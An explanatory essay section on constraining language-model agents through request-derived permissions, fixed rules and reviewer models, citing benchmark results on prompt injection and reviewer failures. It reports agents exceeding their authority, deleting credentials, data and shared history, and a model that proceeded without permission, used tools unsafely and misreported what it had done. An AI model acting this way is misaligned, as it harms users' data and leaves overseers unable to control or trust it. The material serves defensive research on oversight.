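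An agent could use the method more safely by choosing its questions according to the method's uncertainty. The robot that turned off the switch assumed its goal's features were free to change and asked only about the others. An agent that doubts û could also ask about the goal, starting with the features on which the likely objectives disagree most. An agent moved from the greenhouse to the field would ask about the bees first.

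## Language-model agents whose instructions set both the task and its limits

An agent built on a language model usually gets its objective as a request typed by a user. It carries out the request by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or run a command. Designers typically limit these agents with permissions instead of subtracting a penalty for impact, and software blocks any call the permissions don't allow. This works like a list of permitted changes with an unlimited μ on everything else.

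The user's request states the goal, so it takes the place of û. People and software also treat it as a statement of what the user has authorised, so it determines what is exempt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overstep as an action that lies outside A, the set of actions the request explicitly or implicitly authorises, and that either changes something or reads from a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer most of A.

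### One misreading, repeated twice

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to "clean up the old files" in a shared folder. The folder contains drafts of a 2023 report, a signed contract from the same year and this year's budget. The manager wants the drafts gone and has forgotten about the contract.

1. The agent takes "old" to mean "last changed before 2025" and plans to delete the drafts and the contract.
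2. Another language model has written a permission rule from the request. It understood "old" in the same way, so the rule allows the agent to delete any file in the folder last changed before 2025.
3. A reviewer model asks whether the task needed each deletion. The task was to remove old files and the contract is old, so the reviewer approves.

Suppose also that a records officer set a rule last year that no agent may delete a contract. The three safeguards then give these results:

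| Action | Wanted? | Rule from the request | Reviewer | Officer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 2023 drafts | yes | allows | allows | allows |
| Delete the 2023 contract | no | allows | allows | blocks |
| Delete this year's budget | no | blocks | blocks | allows |

The reviewer and the rule from the request both help if the agent goes against the request, for example by deleting the budget. Only the officer's rule saves the contract, because it doesn't depend on what "old" means.

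A careful agent could avoid this outcome by noticing that "old" is vague and asking the manager which files to delete. But a request can also be clear and wrong, which is the same kind of error as rewarding dead bees. If the manager types "delete the 2023 folder" and meant the 2022 one, the agent and the reviewer can both read the sentence correctly, and the rule can reflect it accurately, but the agent will still delete the wrong folder.

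### Permissions written from the request

Fixed permissions are hard to write for an agent that might do almost any job. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for controlling such agents, gives the example of sending money. A rule that allows payments would also allow theft while the agent is summarising an inbox, but a ban would prevent legitimate refunds. The usual remedy is to generate new permissions for each request.

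Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe an early system of this kind, called Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security*. Before the agent acts, a separate language model receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the names of users and files. It writes rules for using the tools, each with a human-readable reason. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it allowed the agent to send mail only as the current user, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it didn't allow the agent to delete any mail. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, so nothing the agent reads later can change them.

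Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four policies on 20 tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email in which an employee asked for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The agent should do this if the user has asked it to act on urgent emails, but not if the user only wants the emails sorted. The completion figures are averages over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
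|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 | yes |
| Generated from the request | 12.0 | yes |

The policy that allowed no changes had the same fault as a penalty on all change, because every task required the agent to write something. The generated policies allowed about as much work as the permissive one but blocked the forwarding when it was inappropriate. The test was small and used invented tasks, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

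*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email requests. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds the email, which asks it to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes wider permissions. A logic solver compares the old rules with the new ones. The new rules take effect at once unless they add a permission, which someone has to approve.

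Tests of Progent used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which text from a third party is meant to divert the agent from its task. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, only 1.0% and 3.9% did, and the agents remained about as useful. These figures assume a careless approver who accepts every new permission. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules and remove inappropriate ones reduced them to zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

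These tests are good evidence that generated permissions protect against outsiders, but they don't cover mistakes in the request, because the user always asks for the right thing. Shi and colleagues assume that the request is harmless, and acknowledge that an ambiguous one may lead Progent to permit more than the task needs.

*Sapien* considers the objection that using one language model to constrain another is circular. It answers that the model writing the policy is much less exposed to whatever makes an agent go wrong. This is convincing for hostile text, which the policy-writing model can avoid reading, but it doesn't help the office manager, whose ambiguous word is in the one text that both models have to read.

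A generated rule can, however, include limits that the request left out. One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's example rules lets an agent organising files delete only temporary ones. The model can add such a limit from its general knowledge of what people want, and if it can see the file names, it may distinguish a contract from a draft. So c, the share of errors that the permissions copy, can be well below 1. But Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that the policies are only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires.

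Generated permissions can also be too narrow. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one model that assigned permissions withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. The second let more tasks go ahead but left more risk. A missing permission usually becomes obvious when the agent gets stuck, but an excessive one may go unnoticed until the agent uses it.

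### Permissions fixed beforehand

A designer can combine generated and fixed permissions. Progent lets an organisation, a developer or a user write general rules that apply to every task. It checks these rules first, and a generated rule can't allow anything they forbid. Administrators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can similarly forbid an action whatever the user's intent, and the software blocks it before it reaches any reviewer model. The records officer's rule would work this way.

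*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes that developers or their tools write the policies before deployment, but prepare different ones for different intentions. The software would then use the office manager's request only to select a policy, not to write one. If it misread the request, it could select the wrong policy, but that policy would still contain whatever limits its writer had included.

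These rules have an advantage because the records officer wrote them last year with contracts in mind, without reading the manager's request. But the officer can protect only things that somebody foresaw, and people proposed impact penalties because of that limitation. An agent with many jobs also needs exceptions to the rules, and someone has to decide whether a particular request qualifies.

Users can set rules in advance themselves, but they may not use them to decide much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model approved some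 actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Participant decides every action | 59.6% |
| Model passes doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 39.6% |

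Advance rules did worst, although the difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about an excess action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The few "never" rules blocked all the excess actions they covered.

When a clear task defined the limits, the reviewer model correctly passed all seven excess actions to the participants, who still approved them 46% of the time.

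Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would want. It was also a simulation, so approving a purchase spent no real money. *OverAct* (2026) distinguishes the tools that a user's literal words require from the tools the user would want the agent to use. It measures excess against the literal words, because that standard gives the same result every time, and doesn't claim that users would object to every excess. A limit taken literally from the request can therefore be too narrow, just as an exemption is too narrow when û omits a benefit.

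### A reviewer that reads the same request

Asking people to approve every action is a weaker safeguard when they approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. In auto mode, a reviewer model makes most of these decisions instead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to persuade it that the user wanted something deleted. The reviewer performed worse when Anthropic included both the explanations and the results.

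The reviewer is instructed to handle ambiguity by treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent found branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. The reviewer is supposed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion would have been permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The same instruction would save the contract in the example of the office manager's files.

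The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to exceed its authority:

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

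In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), both the agent and the reviewer wrongly took this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw only the tool calls. It missed the fewest excessive actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. This is the clearest evidence that the limit depends on the request. A reviewer needs the user's words to recognise wanted actions, but those words also cause many of its mistakes.

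The 17% gives a rough estimate of c. The agent had already gone wrong in all 52 cases, so the 17% corresponds to c + (1 − c) × q in the formula for joint failure. If more than half of the misses came from a misreading the reviewer shared with the agent, c was between about 9% and 17%, which is low enough to make the reviewer well worth having. But the sample is small, and it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Cases where an agent faithfully carried out a mistaken request were less likely to enter the sample, so it provides little evidence about such errors.

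Other evidence suggests that reviewers give a lot of weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of the privileges that agent defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user's own input. That is reasonable if the user meant the instruction, but it offers no protection if the instruction was a mistake. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that uses model judges, people agreed with 97% of the judgements in a validation sample about whether an agent had exceeded its permission. One disagreement arose because a judge treated information in the context as part of the permission, while a person read the permission more narrowly.

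Without a reviewer, a tired user often has to check the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the result is consistent with Yan's finding that people approve much of what a reviewer questions.

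### Ignored limits and inherited mistakes

An agent can exceed its authority in two ways. It may ignore a correct limit, and a stricter check on the agent would help with that. Or the limit may contain the same mistake as the request, so that a stricter check only enforces the mistake more reliably.

Qu and colleagues tried to measure how much depends on stating the limit. They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained two pieces of rubbish and the only copy of some credentials. Of the four products they ran on this request, three deleted the credentials. They then wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. These are the results for Claude Code with three different models:

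| Model | Overstepped, limits stated | Overstepped, limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The agents rarely ignored stated limits, so most of the oversteps in these scenarios happened because the request omitted the limits and the agent guessed wrongly. But the effect of stating the limits was much smaller in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the files and other features. For GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, while the overall rate of overstepping was 12.8%. The first result may apply mainly to situations that are unusually sensitive to wording.

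The software around the model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues switched off reviewers such as auto mode for these tests. Stopping to ask helps with either kind of failure, provided the user recognises the problem.

The most prominent recent case looks more like an agent ignoring its limits. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*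 adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remained hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An obstacle may be a technical fault the user wants the agent to get round or a limit the user wants it to respect, and users often don't specify which. Some of Astra's failures may therefore have involved unclear limits, although misreading the request can't explain why it concealed its actions. Agents have also exceeded their limits outside tests. Qu and colleagues and Digital Trends mention incidents that include deleted company data and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

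The evidence that agents exceed their limits is strong. Anthropic's 52 cases also provide direct evidence that a reviewer can repeat an agent's misreading of a vague request. There is almost no evidence about clear but mistaken requests, because the benchmarks treat the request, or a scope the researchers wrote for it, as correct. For example, if the office manager names the wrong folder and the agent deletes it, *OverAct* would record no excess.

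Testing this would require requests with deliberate mistakes and a separate record of what the user wanted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) already provides part of the design by presenting the same operation under four authorisations to see whether a reviewer tells them apart. Researchers could add cases in which the authorisation names the wrong folder, then compare a rule generated from the request with one that someone else set in advance. The generated rule should do worse in those cases, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.
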